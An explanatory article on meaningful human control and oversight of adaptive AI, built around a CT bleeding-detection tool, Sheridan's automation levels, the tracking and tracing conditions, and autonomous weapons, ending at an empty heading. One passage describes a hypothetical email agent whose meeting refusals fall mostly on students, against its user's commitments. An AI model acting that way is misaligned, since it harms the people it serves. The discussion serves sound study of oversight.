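# Meaningful human control and human-machine teaming in the supervision of adaptive AI systems

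## What is being supervised, and what forms can human supervision take?

Meaningful human control of an AI system means controlling it well enough that its behavior responds to human reasons and some person can fairly bear responsibility for what it does. The phrase spread from arguments about autonomous weapons into work on cars, hospitals and public administration. Human oversight, a narrower term, is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system in use and intervening to reduce its risks. Human-machine teaming is an arrangement in which people and AI agents share a task and reassign roles as conditions change. Engineers had decades of experience with people supervising machines, especially in cockpits and nuclear plants, before anyone applied these ideas to modern AI. Unlike most of those machines, an AI system may change after its designers release it.

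A hospital tool that flags bleeding on head CT scans can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Such bleeding can kill within hours, but scans wait in a queue, called the worklist, until a radiologist reads them. In April 2023 the FDA (2023), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, cleared one such tool, Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma, a neural network that its developer trained on more than 200,000 radiologist-labelled scans. When the tool detects one of four kinds of bleeding, it notifies the hospital's software, which can move the scan up the worklist. It never lowers a scan's priority. Under the clearance, clinicians are not to base a decision on its result alone or treat a missing flag as proof that there is no bleed.

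Someone also has to choose how readily the tool flags a scan. In the company's tests on thin-slice scans, the tool at its lowest threshold caught 91.4% of acute subdural and epidural bleeds (blood collecting between the brain and the skull) and correctly did not flag 86.7% of scans without such a bleed. At the highest threshold, it missed more bleeds, catching 86.5%, but raised fewer false alarms, correctly not flagging 96.9% of scans without one.

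### Four ways a system changes after release

An adaptive AI system is one whose behaviour changes after release, whether through learning, updates, memory or new data. EU law uses a narrower notion. The AI Act lists "adaptiveness" in its definition of an AI system, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain the term as self-learning, meaning that the system's behaviour changes during use and the same input may later give a different result. Adaptiveness is optional, so a system that never learns after release can still count as AI. The Commission also distinguishes adaptiveness from autonomy, the degree to which a system works without human involvement. For example, a bleeding detector could retrain itself every night but only give advice, or remain unchanged for years and act without human involvement.

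Supervisors have to deal with changes that developers make as well as changes a system learns on its own. A detector that learned from radiologists' corrections would behave differently in June than in January, without anyone having decided on the difference. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared a related tool, Brainomix 360 Hyperdensity, which outlines and measures dense areas on head scans that may be blood. Its algorithm is "locked", so it doesn't learn from the scans it processes. But the FDA also approved a plan for later changes, and the company can make any change that fits the plan without a new filing. The tool a radiologist uses could therefore change from one day to the next under the same name.

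Users also change AI systems. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, discuss foundation models, large general-purpose models trained on vast datasets. People steer these models with written prompts, and some users fine-tune them by training them further on their own examples. An assistant with a memory changes even more easily, because notes from past sessions shape its later answers. If a hospital fine-tuned a detector on its own patients, the detector would differ somewhat from the one the regulator examined.

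Software can also stay the same while its surroundings change, which is one form of drift. It still gives the same scan the same score, but the scans it receives are different. According to its clearance, the Annalise tool caught 91.4% of subdural and epidural bleeds on slices up to 1.5 mm thick and 82.4% on thicker ones, at the same threshold. A hospital that switched to thicker slices without changing the threshold should expect more misses.

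### The tool and everything around it

Whether a flag helps a patient depends on the algorithm, but also on factors such as who is on shift, how the worklist displays the flag, and what the protocol requires staff to do next. The technology and the people, rules and organisations through which it works form a socio-technical system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) examines a bleeding detector much like this one and counts the clinicians, the clinical protocols and the image archive as parts of the system that needs overseeing. Viewed across that whole system, the tool is less reassuring than it first seems. It never lowers a scan's priority, but every scan it moves up the queue makes the others wait longer, including any with a bleed it missed.

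Some socio-technical systems are also complex adaptive systems, whose many parts interact and adjust to one another, so that nobody can predict the behaviour of the whole from the parts. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, contrasts them with merely complicated systems, such as an aircraft engine, which experts can take apart and predict. Paz's example of a complex system is a university. A student who misses one gateway course may fall behind in a whole sequence, so a small cause has a large effect. Students pick courses with the rules in mind, departments adjust what they offer to match enrolments, and unintended bottlenecks appear. Curricula outlive their original purpose because the university has hired staff and built laboratories around them.

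A radiology department could go the same way. Staff might begin to skim unflagged scans. Managers might then notice that urgent cases move quickly and trim the night shift, and the remaining staff might skim more. The detection rates in the clearance came from testing the algorithm by itself, which could not have ruled out this chain of events. Viewing the department as a complex adaptive system explains why, although it does not predict these events.

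### Sheridan's five roles and ten levels

The engineer Thomas Sheridan gave the study of human supervision much of its vocabulary. In supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a machine carries out the task. On Sheridan's strict definition the person's commands are intermittent, and the computer handles the continuous, moment-to-moment control between them. Tsamados and colleagues reproduce Sheridan's breakdown of the supervisor's work into five roles, in order of time. In the hospital they might look like this:

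1. Plan: the head of radiology decides which scans the tool will process and what staff will use the flags for.
2. Teach: technicians set the threshold and connect the tool to the worklist. (The developer did most of the teaching earlier, with the labelled scans.)
3. Monitor: radiologists compare the flags with what they see on the scans, and a safety officer follows the error rates.
4. Intervene: a radiologist moves a missed bleed to the top of the list, or the safety officer switches the tool off.
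5. Learn: the department reviews its missed cases and changes the threshold or the protocol.

Sheridan's definition allows for more than one supervisor, and a hospital needs several. The order of the steps is harder to keep with an adaptive system, because teaching continues after release, sometimes with nobody assigned to it, and the machine that staff monitor in step three may differ from the one they planned for in step one. Tsamados and colleagues similarly argue that frequent updates and fine-tuning of foundation models move people through the stages of control faster and make those stages harder to tell apart.

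Sheridan is best known for the ten levels of automation that he and the engineer W. L. Verplank set out in a 1978 report on undersea robots. At level 1 the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it suggests one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person is free to ignore. Level 5 is "Computer selects an action and implements it if human approves". At level 6 the computer acts without waiting for approval but "informs human in plenty of time to stop it". From level 7 upwards the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the person. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

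The scale became very popular, more so than Sheridan wished. According to Tsamados and colleagues, he has called it a rudimentary, qualitative idea, meant only as a way to think about machine behaviour and human roles. *Unsafe At Any Level*, a Communications of the ACM critique of the similar levels that US regulators use for automated cars, quotes Sheridan's remark that the scale was never "a prescription for designing automation".

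The bleeding detector has no single level of automation, because a level belongs to a task and the tool has a part in two. When it sorts the worklist, it sits at about level 7, since it can get a scan moved up without asking anyone and then notifies the staff. As an aid to diagnosis, it sits nearer level 3, because it makes a suggestion that the radiologist need not follow. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe a partial repair from 2000, which splits a task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it, and gives each stage its own level. This describes the tool better, but it does not tell a designer which level is right for a given job or settle who answers for the result. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises a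 review by the human-factors researcher David Kaber, who lists among the standing criticisms that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes".

### In, on and out of the loop

In policy debates, three broader categories have largely replaced the ten levels. A person is in the loop when the system cannot act until that person approves, and on the loop when the system acts by itself unless that person stops it. People are out of the loop when the system acts and nobody is in a position to approve or stop the action. The border between "in" and "on" falls almost exactly between levels 5 and 6 of the older scale.

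Cummings and colleagues describe two modes for the US Patriot air-defence missile. In the semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch, which engineers call management by consent. In the automatic mode, or management by exception, the operator has about 15 seconds to veto the computer's choice. Cummings and colleagues judge this too short to sort out false targets and tell friend from foe, so this is supervision "on the loop" without the "plenty of time" of level 6. The hospital's software could ask a radiologist to confirm each change to the worklist (in the loop), or make the change at once and let the radiologist reverse it (on the loop). If the hospital let the tool sign off unflagged scans as normal and nobody read them, people would be out of the loop, and the FDA's clearance excludes that use.

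"Out of the loop" has a second meaning, which causes a lot of confusion. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use it to describe the state of mind of an operator who, after long periods of passive watching, loses track of what the system is doing and reacts slowly or wrongly when it fails. *Unsafe At Any Level* warns that drivers who only monitor a car can drift into this state while remaining "in the loop" on paper. A job description therefore doesn't show whether a person is out of the loop in this second sense.

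Machine-learning engineers use "human in the loop" in another sense. They mean that people take part in training by labelling examples, correcting outputs or ranking answers so that the model can learn from them. The radiologists who labelled the 200,000 scans were in the loop in this sense, but they may never have met a patient whose scan the finished tool would process, and they had no power to stop the tool. A company that promises a human in the loop may therefore mean only that people helped train the system.

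### Control, oversight, teaming and responsibility

These four words often stand in for one another, and a good many disagreements about AI come down to that.

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as deliberate activity that an organisation assigns to particular people, often dividing it among several. The overseers monitor the system and intervene when judgment, set criteria or the law requires it, and they succeed if they reduce the likelihood and severity of harm. In their version of the CT case, the clinicians who use the flags are doing the task, while a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift are doing the oversight. The distinction depends more on what people are assigned to do than on their job titles, and it is not always clear, since the same framework also counts a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient as an overseer.

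Oversight is supposed to achieve control, but it can fail to. An auditor who reads last month's figures but cannot change the threshold is overseeing the tool without controlling it. The philosophical account of meaningful control sets two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons change. Tracing means that the behaviour leads back to a person who understands both the behaviour and their own responsibility for it.

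Teaming, like supervisory control, is a way of arranging the work. The CT tool is not a teammate in this sense because its role is fixed, so it always flags and the radiologist always reads. A system would come closer if it took over the measuring when the list grew long, handed doubtful scans back with its reasons, and gave up the job when the radiologist asked for it. Tsamados and colleagues think that control of foundation models will have to come from this kind of collaboration. The definition of teaming doesn't depend on whether they are right. Many products are marketed with the word "team" even though the roles are fixed.

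Responsibility concerns who can fairly answer for an outcome. It ought to follow control, but organisations can assign it separately. According to Gaube and colleagues, oversight fails most seriously when people receive responsibility without the agency to prevent the harm. Suppose the tool misses a bleed, and the scan waits four hours behind flagged ones. The night radiologist could have reordered the list but had no reason to. The safety officer had seen misses rise since the scanner settings changed but had no authority to switch the tool off. The developer had tested the tool and published its error rates. Each was doing part of the supervising. If none of them can fairly answer for the delay, although it seems that someone should, the hospital has what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

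## When does human control count as meaningful?

### A phrase from the arguments over weapons

Article 36, a British non-profit that campaigns against unnecessary harm from weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the phrase to the group's commentary on British policy towards autonomous weapons. Governments and activists had already talked about "human control" of weapons, and Article 36 added the word "meaningful". In *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a memo for diplomats who met in Geneva in November 2013, the group asked what would count as "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

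The word "meaningful" distinguishes real control from merely being in the loop. A person who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on, and knows nothing else about the target, is in the loop but doesn't meaningfully control the attack.

The memo also describes a weapon already in service, the sensor-fused artillery shell. A commander fires the shell into a chosen area, where its sensors search for a stored pattern, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first match. The commander never chooses the specific target, and a tractor or a school bus might give off similar heat. Article 36 still counted the limits on area and time as a form of control. If the area is small and fixed and the time window is short, the commander should know what else is in the area and can call off the attack. So even in 2013, "meaningful human control" did not mean that a person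 approves every target.

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the researcher Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who ran Article 36, tried to define meaningful human control. They started from two premises that they expected most people to share. The first is that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a button because a computer prompts them, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. It follows that some human control is required and that it must be substantive, but the premises leave open how much is needed.

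Roff and Moyes then list what improves control of any technology. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent enough for an ordinary user to find out what it is doing. The user needs accurate information about the outcome they want, how the technology works and the place where it will operate. Someone must start the process while that information is still accurate, and a person or another system must be able to intervene in time to affect the outcome, which could mean within picoseconds or days, depending on the setting. Identifiable people must be accountable for what happens, including people in the organisations that produced the technology.

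All of these come in degrees. A commander is less able to foresee what a weapon will do if it is less predictable, or if it operates in a busier place, over a wider area or for longer. Roff and Moyes give no figure for how much foresight is enough, and they expect states to decide that politically. That is a fair position for a diplomatic briefing, but a designer working from their checklist cannot tell when a system has passed.

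### Why presence and influence are not enough

Philosophers of free will have long argued about how much control a person needs over an action to deserve blame or praise for it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) looked to that debate for a standard, and thought a version of it should apply when a machine carries out the action.

They first explain why simpler tests fail. Presence is not enough because a person at the controls may influence only the least important parts of the process, or lack the information and options to use their influence. Causal influence is also insufficient, since someone may contribute a great deal to an outcome, and intentionally, without understanding what the machine can do, or in circumstances where they cannot respond properly. Similarly, some kinds of legal liability require little more than that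 a person caused the harm, but criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A state could pass a rule that makes the operator answer for everything, but if the operator lacked the control that guilt presupposes, the rule would be unfair, and courts might find it hard to enforce.

The positive account starts from the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who think people can be responsible for their actions even if all those actions have causes. On their theory, a person is responsible for an action when they have guidance control over it. The process that led to the action must be the person's own, and it must be moderately responsive to reasons. A process is moderately responsive if, in a fair range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognize a strong reason to act differently and to act on it.

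An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street in need of rescue may agree that they ought to help but be unable to leave the house. They lack guidance control because they recognise the reason to help but cannot act on it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well but fails the ownership test because the reasons are somebody else's. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the outcome, because they knowingly adopted that way of deciding.

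Like a coin toss, an autonomous weapon or a bleeding detector is a decision procedure outside the human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and apply Fischer and Ravizza's conditions to the whole arrangement of people and technology. They adapt responsiveness to reasons into a condition they call tracking, and ownership into one they call tracing.

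### Tracking and tracing

Tracking, an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, concerns what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose a television viewer sees Federer serving for the Wimbledon title against Nadal, switches off, and concludes that Federer is this year's champion. In fact, rain had stopped this year's final, and the broadcaster was showing last year's, which Federer won. When play resumes, Federer wins again. The viewer's belief is true and rests on decent evidence, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost this year.

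The same test works for machines. Let R be a reason that bears on what a system should do, and B the behaviour that R calls for. The system tracks R if two conditionals hold:

1. If R were present, the system would do B.
2. If R were absent, the system would not do B.

A good record establishes neither, because it covers only the situations that came up. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an image classifier that correctly distinguished wolves from huskies in new pictures. Most of the wolves in its training photographs had stood on snow and the huskies had not, so the classifier had learned to detect snow and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

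A system under meaningful control has to track both facts and human reasons. If children are present at a military target, the system must detect them and change its behavior because the people behind it have a strong reason not to hurt children. A probabilistic system can qualify, and how reliable it must be depends on its purpose. Designers can also meet the tracking requirement by changing the system's surroundings. A driverless car that copes badly with cyclists could still be under meaningful control if it can only use roads without cyclists.

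Tracing means looking for responsibility in earlier choices. A drunk driver cannot control the car properly at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because they could have refused the drink or left the car at home. With complex machines, other people may be responsible. A pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system ought to check beforehand that the cockpit is set up so they can do their duty in an emergency. A pilot who skips the check may be responsible for a collision. If the pilot did everything right and the fault lay in the design, the people who built or inspected the system are responsible.

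Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person involved in designing or using the system to meet two conditions. That person must be able to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and must also be able to understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects.

The bleeding detector shows how tracking might hold while tracing fails. Suppose the tool does everything the patients could want. It becomes more sensitive when slices are thick, and when the doctors decide patients on blood thinners should come first, the worklist is reordered to match. The developer's engineers know which bleeds it tends to miss, but assume hospitals will be responsible for how they use it. The radiologists accept that responsibility, but after an hour's training they believe the tool misses almost nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between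 programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overrate it. They conclude that no one satisfies the tracing condition, which leaves a responsibility gap.

Suppose the head of radiology signs a three-year contract for a tool whose threshold only the vendor can change. She has studied its error rates and knows that patients and colleagues will hold her to account for the choice. A year later the hospital installs scanners that produce thicker slices, and she wants a lower threshold because the tool will now miss some bleeds. The contract doesn't allow the change, and the hospital has planned its night rota around the tool, so the tool keeps running as before. Tracing holds because responsibility leads back to her decision to sign, much as the drunk driver's leads back to the decision to drink. Tracking fails because the tool's behaviour hasn't changed in response to her new reasons.

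### Proximal and distal reasons

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) discusses at length the work of Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who sort reasons by how closely they bear on a system's behaviour. Proximal reasons are simple and close to the action in time, such as the intention to turn the wheel now. Distal reasons, such as plans and values, are more complex and further from the action. In their example, a driver steers right to leave the motorway, but also wants to get home, be in bed early and do well at work the next day, and these reasons all help to explain the turn. Traffic law is at the distal end of the scale, and the reasons behind it belong more to society than to the driver.

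The person closest to a machine's controls does not necessarily have the most control over it. In a 2016 crash that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention, a car in automatic mode misclassified a large white truck as sky, and the driver died. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, so it did track his proximal reasons, meaning his immediate intentions. But once he stopped paying attention, it could not respond to his standing reason to arrive alive, because it neither recognised the truck nor pulled over when he ignored its warnings. A car that pulled over by itself would have been more automated and, on their account, under better human control.

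Distal reasons matter more when a system takes many small steps. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence and declines meetings on her behalf. Each refusal makes sense by itself, so no single one would reveal a problem. Over a week, though, the refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice, and the leader regards supervising students as one of her main commitments.

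When proximal and distal reasons conflict, the system needs a rule. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketched one for cars, under which the car acts on a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one, and among the reasons that pass, acts on the most proximal. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, retells their story of Lucy, who takes the wheel of her automated car because she feels like driving. The car lets her drive until she fails to slow down for an obstruction, then takes back control. This rule puts safety and the law ahead of the driver's wishes. A different rule could favour the driver's freedom, and the scale of reasons provides no basis for choosing between the two rules.

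### Whose reasons, and which kind?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately left open whose reasons should count. The reasons must be human and relevant, but they may belong to an operator, a designer, a legislator or someone else in the chain. Two people who accept the theory can therefore disagree about whether a particular car or weapon is under meaningful control.

The word "reason" is ambiguous, and Veluwenkamp thinks most writers on meaningful control have misread it. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain, and it stays dry, she had a motivating reason but no normative one. These writers often explain "reasons" as intentions, plans or goals, which are close to motivating reasons.

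Veluwenkamp objects that defining control in terms of motivating reasons separates the theory from its foundation in Fischer and Ravizza's account. Fischer and Ravizza deny that a drug addict who constantly acts on strong motivating reasons is in control, because the addict cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. A machine that faithfully carried out its user's wishes, even mistaken ones, would have the same defect. On Veluwenkamp's reading, a system must track the reasons people actually have, whether or not they are aware of them.

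This correction seems to overturn one of the original conclusions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. They conclude that the weapon meets both conditions, since it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad, and the commander understands what it will do. They say this shows that meaningful control does not guarantee good conduct. But if only normative reasons count, the weapon fails to track the most important ones, such as the presence of civilians. The commander is still plainly to blame, but the explanation has to rest on tracing alone.

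Veluwenkamp argues for a similar division of labour on different grounds. Classical utilitarians hold that everyone has the same moral reason, to maximise happiness, and philosophers call such reasons agent-neutral. If all reasons are agent-neutral, a car that tracks the operator's reasons also tracks the designer's, and nobody can use tracking to determine which of them is responsible for a crash. A defender of the theory could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but would then have to take sides in an old dispute in ethics. The defender could also return to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, but only by giving up the support of Fischer and Ravizza. Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracking govern how the system behaves and leave responsibility entirely to tracing.

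Baum and colleagues try to preserve both functions of tracking by arguing that people's roles in a task give them reasons of their own. A supervisor, for example, owes something to her own students that other people do not. They accept that this answer covers only cases where someone occupies such a role. It fits a research leader with a digital secretary well. It fits less well in a hospital, where the radiologist, the safety officer and the vendor all have some role-based reason to prevent the same missed bleed, so distinguishing among them would still depend largely on tracing.

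Kozlovski doubts that normative reasons are always the right ones to track. Suppose a gambling addict tells an automated car to drive to a casino, intending to gamble away a child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is not obvious that the car should refuse. If the passenger instead wanted to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge, it seems that the car should refuse. Designers would have to decide in advance which reasons the car should respond to.

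Kozlovski's main complaint is that the proposals so far assume that the right reasons, properly weighed, will point to one answer, and often they don't. Joseph Raz gave the example of a person who must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they are not equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law ought to settle the matter, and for most people it wouldn't. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination. An officer who faces a mutiny over unpaid wages might negotiate or punish, and more data or computing power might not reveal the best response, because there may not be one.

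If the reasons don't require a single answer, nobody can check a system's behaviour against one. Kozlovski suspects that the scale of proximal and distal reasons would need a numerical score for each reason, and that the numbers would be invented. That may be a little harsh, since the scale can rank reasons by closeness without measuring their importance. But a ranking doesn't help when two equally distant reasons conflict.

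Tracing is also weaker when the reasons leave a choice open. Suppose a system recommends that a donated organ go to patient A and not patient B, and cites A's age. Other factors favoured B, and either choice would have been defensible. The doctor who signs off cannot explain why A came first, because A's age is not enough to justify the ranking. The system could return such cases without a recommendation, but it would be much less useful if they were common. Kozlovski leaves the solution to later research. Somebody still has to make the choice, and if a designer has built it into the software, the doctor needs to know how it was made.

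### Is the idea too vague?

Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that "meaningful human control" still has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised the term as subjective and ambiguous. UNIDIR noted in 2014 that people attach different meanings to the same facts, and that speakers had begun to drop "over individual attacks" from the phrase. Listeners could no longer tell whether the speakers wanted control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack.

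Moyes replied to the critics in a 2016 background paper for Article 36. He wrote that delegates could replace "meaningful" with "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" and would still have to work out what human control involves. UNIDIR similarly points out that the law of war already contains terms it does not define, such as "unnecessary suffering".

An open definition of meaningful human control suits diplomats better than engineers. States can agree on the term and settle its meaning over years of practice, but a hospital that has to set a threshold this month can't wait that long. The tracking and tracing conditions give the hospital something to test. Staff can check whether the tool's behaviour would change if a relevant reason changed (tracking), and whether someone understands the tool and accepts responsibility for it (tracing). The words "relevant" and "sufficient" are still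 somewhat vague, but they are easier to debate than an open term.

Defining meaningful human control more precisely can have unexpected results. UNIDIR cites the analyst Paul Scharre, who noticed that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed in 2014.

### Does it fit real operations, and does it add to the law?

Another complaint is that people in this debate picture a lone operator beside a machine, when armed forces don't work that way. Ekelhof made this point in 2019 using the example of an ordinary air strike by a crewed jet. Before take-off, specialists identify a military compound, fix its coordinates, choose a GPS-guided bomb and estimate the risk to civilians. The pilot flies there at night, through cloud and heavy rain, and cannot see enough to revise that estimate. The onboard computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot agrees,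 and the bomb guides itself to the target. The pilot therefore makes the last decision without knowing much about what it will do.

Ekelhof concludes that people should look for control in the military organisation as a whole, where different people hold different parts of it. Article 36 could accept most of this. Moyes allows that a commander's information may come from many people and systems, but insists that at some point it must come together in one informed judgement. Under the tracing condition, planners, lawyers and pilots can likewise divide the work as long as at least one of them understands the weapon and its likely effects and accepts responsibility for using it. Ekelhof's example counts against the view that last-minute approval is enough, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had already rejected.

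Critics also say that the phrase "meaningful human control" adds nothing because the law of war already regulates attacks. This objection matters because the group Article 36 argued for making control over individual attacks a legal requirement, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*.

Moyes agrees that existing law goes a long way towards requiring human control. Its rules address human beings, "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must judge each attack in the circumstances of the time and cancel it if necessary. But the law does not fix how large an attack can be. One attack may involve several strikes on several vehicles. If a weapon hunts vehicles over an ever wider area and for ever longer, a commander might still call the whole operation one attack and make a single legal judgement about a region they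 know little about. National reviews of new weapons might not catch this, because the weapon itself would broaden the concept of an attack that reviewers apply.

The argument does identify a gap in the law. States could also fill it by agreeing on limits, in hours and square kilometres, to what counts as one attack. Moyes admits that the key elements of human control don't supply those limits by themselves.

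### Deciding at the time or deciding in advance

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a disagreement between scholars of autonomous weapons over how close to the action the human decision must come. Asaro and O'Connell hold that a human operator must always take a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. Roorda thinks careful planning can be enough, without anyone approving the strike itself. On this view, commanders who follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons will release an autonomous weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and if they release it anywhere else, they are clearly to blame.

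A person who decides late can use new information, such as people entering the target area or a change in the commander's aims. But a person who has only a few seconds and no information except the machine's prompt is just pressing the fire button when prompted. The operator of a Patriot missile system in automatic mode is uncomfortably close to that position.

Planners have time to test a weapon, consult lawyers and argue, but their information goes out of date, and they have to predict what the weapon will encounter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda on the principle, because neither tracking nor tracing requires the controlling person to be nearby in space or time. But they doubt that today's commanders could meet the demands this would place on them. Following Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, they list what a general would have to consider before releasing such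 a weapon, including its accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off at once. A general may be officially required to weigh all this and still be unable to. Tracing fails if commanders overrate the weapon or do not feel that its actions are theirs, even if they have followed the procedure.

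Article 36 takes a position between the two. A commander who fires a sensor-fused shell decides shortly before the strike, but chooses an area rather than a particular vehicle. On Moyes's reading of the law, a machine may hit several objects within one attack, but a person must judge each further attack before the machine begins it. One human decision can therefore cover several strikes, but only within a limited area and period.

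Hospitals face a milder version of the choice. A radiologist who had to confirm every change to the worklist on a busy night could easily end up approving changes without reviewing them. A department can avoid that by fixing the threshold and the protocol in advance and letting the tool run, but it then depends on the tool, the scans and the patients staying close to what it expected when it chose the settings.

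## Why are systems that learn and adapt harder to control?

An adaptive system can move away in several ways from the conditions its supervisors planned for, and a remedy for one kind of change may not fix another.

### Drift and updates

Data drift is a change in a system's inputs, and concept drift is a change in the right answer for a given input. A hospital that switched to thicker CT slices would cause data drift, and the Annalise tool would miss roughly twice as many subdural and epidural bleeds. A bank's fraud detector would face concept drift if criminals began making the small, regular payments that used to indicate an honest customer.

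Data drift is easier to catch. The scan files record slice thickness, so the hospital could notice the change the same day. But the bank has to find out which payments were fraudulent, and customers may take weeks to complain.

People who are used to one version of a system can miss the errors of the next. Suppose a bleeding detector misses ten bleeds in a hundred, mostly thin ones along the skull, and the radiologists have learned to look there. An update cuts the misses to six, but these are deep in the brain, so the radiologists' habit of checking along the skull no longer catches them. Whoever approves the update needs to know where the new version's errors occur as well as how many there are.

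### Unpredictable outputs

The detector at least gives the same scan the same score until someone changes the detector. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a small change in its wording can alter them further. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts.

Developers also find it hard to predict what a new model will be able to do. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) points out that a model's average error in training falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills can appear suddenly. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics questions of which earlier models had solved 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for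 several years. A supervisor's list of things to watch for may therefore be based on what the previous model could do.

A system can be controllable even if its individual outputs are unpredictable. A supervisor can limit what the system may do and track how often it errs, just as an insurer can set sensible premiums without knowing which houses will burn down.

### A feedback loop, step by step

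Suppose a city uses software to assign its ten food inspectors to two districts, North and South. Restaurants in both break the rules equally often, but by chance the city's records list 51 violations in North and 49 in South. The software sends all ten inspectors to the district with more recorded violations. They find ten violations each round, and the software adds these to the records.

| Rounds completed | North's record | South's record | North's share |
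|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 49 | 51% |
| 1 | 61 | 49 | 55% |
| 2 | 71 | 49 | 59% |
| 3 | 81 | 49 | 62% |
| 4 | 91 | 49 | 65% |
| 5 | 101 | 49 | 67% |

If a manager must approve each dispatch, the manager has no reason to refuse, because North does have more violations on record each time and the inspectors find ten more when they get there. The manager cannot see that they would have found ten in South too. Even if South's true rate were double North's, the record after five rounds would still be 101 to 49. The system fails the tracking condition because its behaviour does not change with the districts' true violation rates, which ought to guide it.

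This example is deliberately crude, but a gentler rule has a similar problem. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models software that sends a police officer to one of two areas at random, with odds in proportion to the crimes on record. If the true crime rates are equal, each area's share of visits settles at a value that depends on the starting record and on luck. If the areas start with 51 and 49 recorded crimes and the software adds one crime at a time, the first area's share would usually end up between about 41% and 61%. If the true rates are 10% and 11%, the second area eventually gets all the visits.

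They also ran simulations using police records and estimated drug use from Oakland, California. Deploying officers in line with estimated drug use would have sent 56.7% of them to the area with the most recorded incidents and the rest to the area with the second most. The simulated loop eventually sent 100% to the first area. Adding crimes that residents reported themselves reduced the error but did not remove it. There are no field data on what happened to real patrols, and the simulations assume that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, though real records are probably less accurate than that.

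Ensign and colleagues propose discarding findings from each area in proportion to how often officers visit it. If 90% of visits go to area A and 10% to area B, the software ignores 90% of what officers find in A and 10% of what they find in B. When the true rates in the two areas are equal, both then add to the record equally, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. In the simulations, this brought deployment back to roughly the right split.

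The remedy would not work for the food inspectors, though, because all their visits go to North. The software would discard everything they found, and the record would stay at 51 to 49. Someone has to send a few inspectors to South. If two of the ten went, they would find about two violations, and the other eight would find about eight. The city would then see that inspectors find about one violation each in both districts, so the districts are alike.

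So people have to control the loop as well as each dispatch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes another position for people, "over the loop", where they set objectives and review overall performance. This avoids rubber-stamping, but people over the loop notice harm to individuals late. In the inspection case, even a reviewer who looked at the totals could wrongly take 101 to 49 as proof that North needs the inspectors. The reviewer needs to see the number of visits beside the number of violations and have the authority to change the dispatch rule. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, a person who oversees individual cases can report a suspicious pattern to people who oversee the whole system, so the manager would have someone to tell about a doubt.

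### When people and other systems adapt

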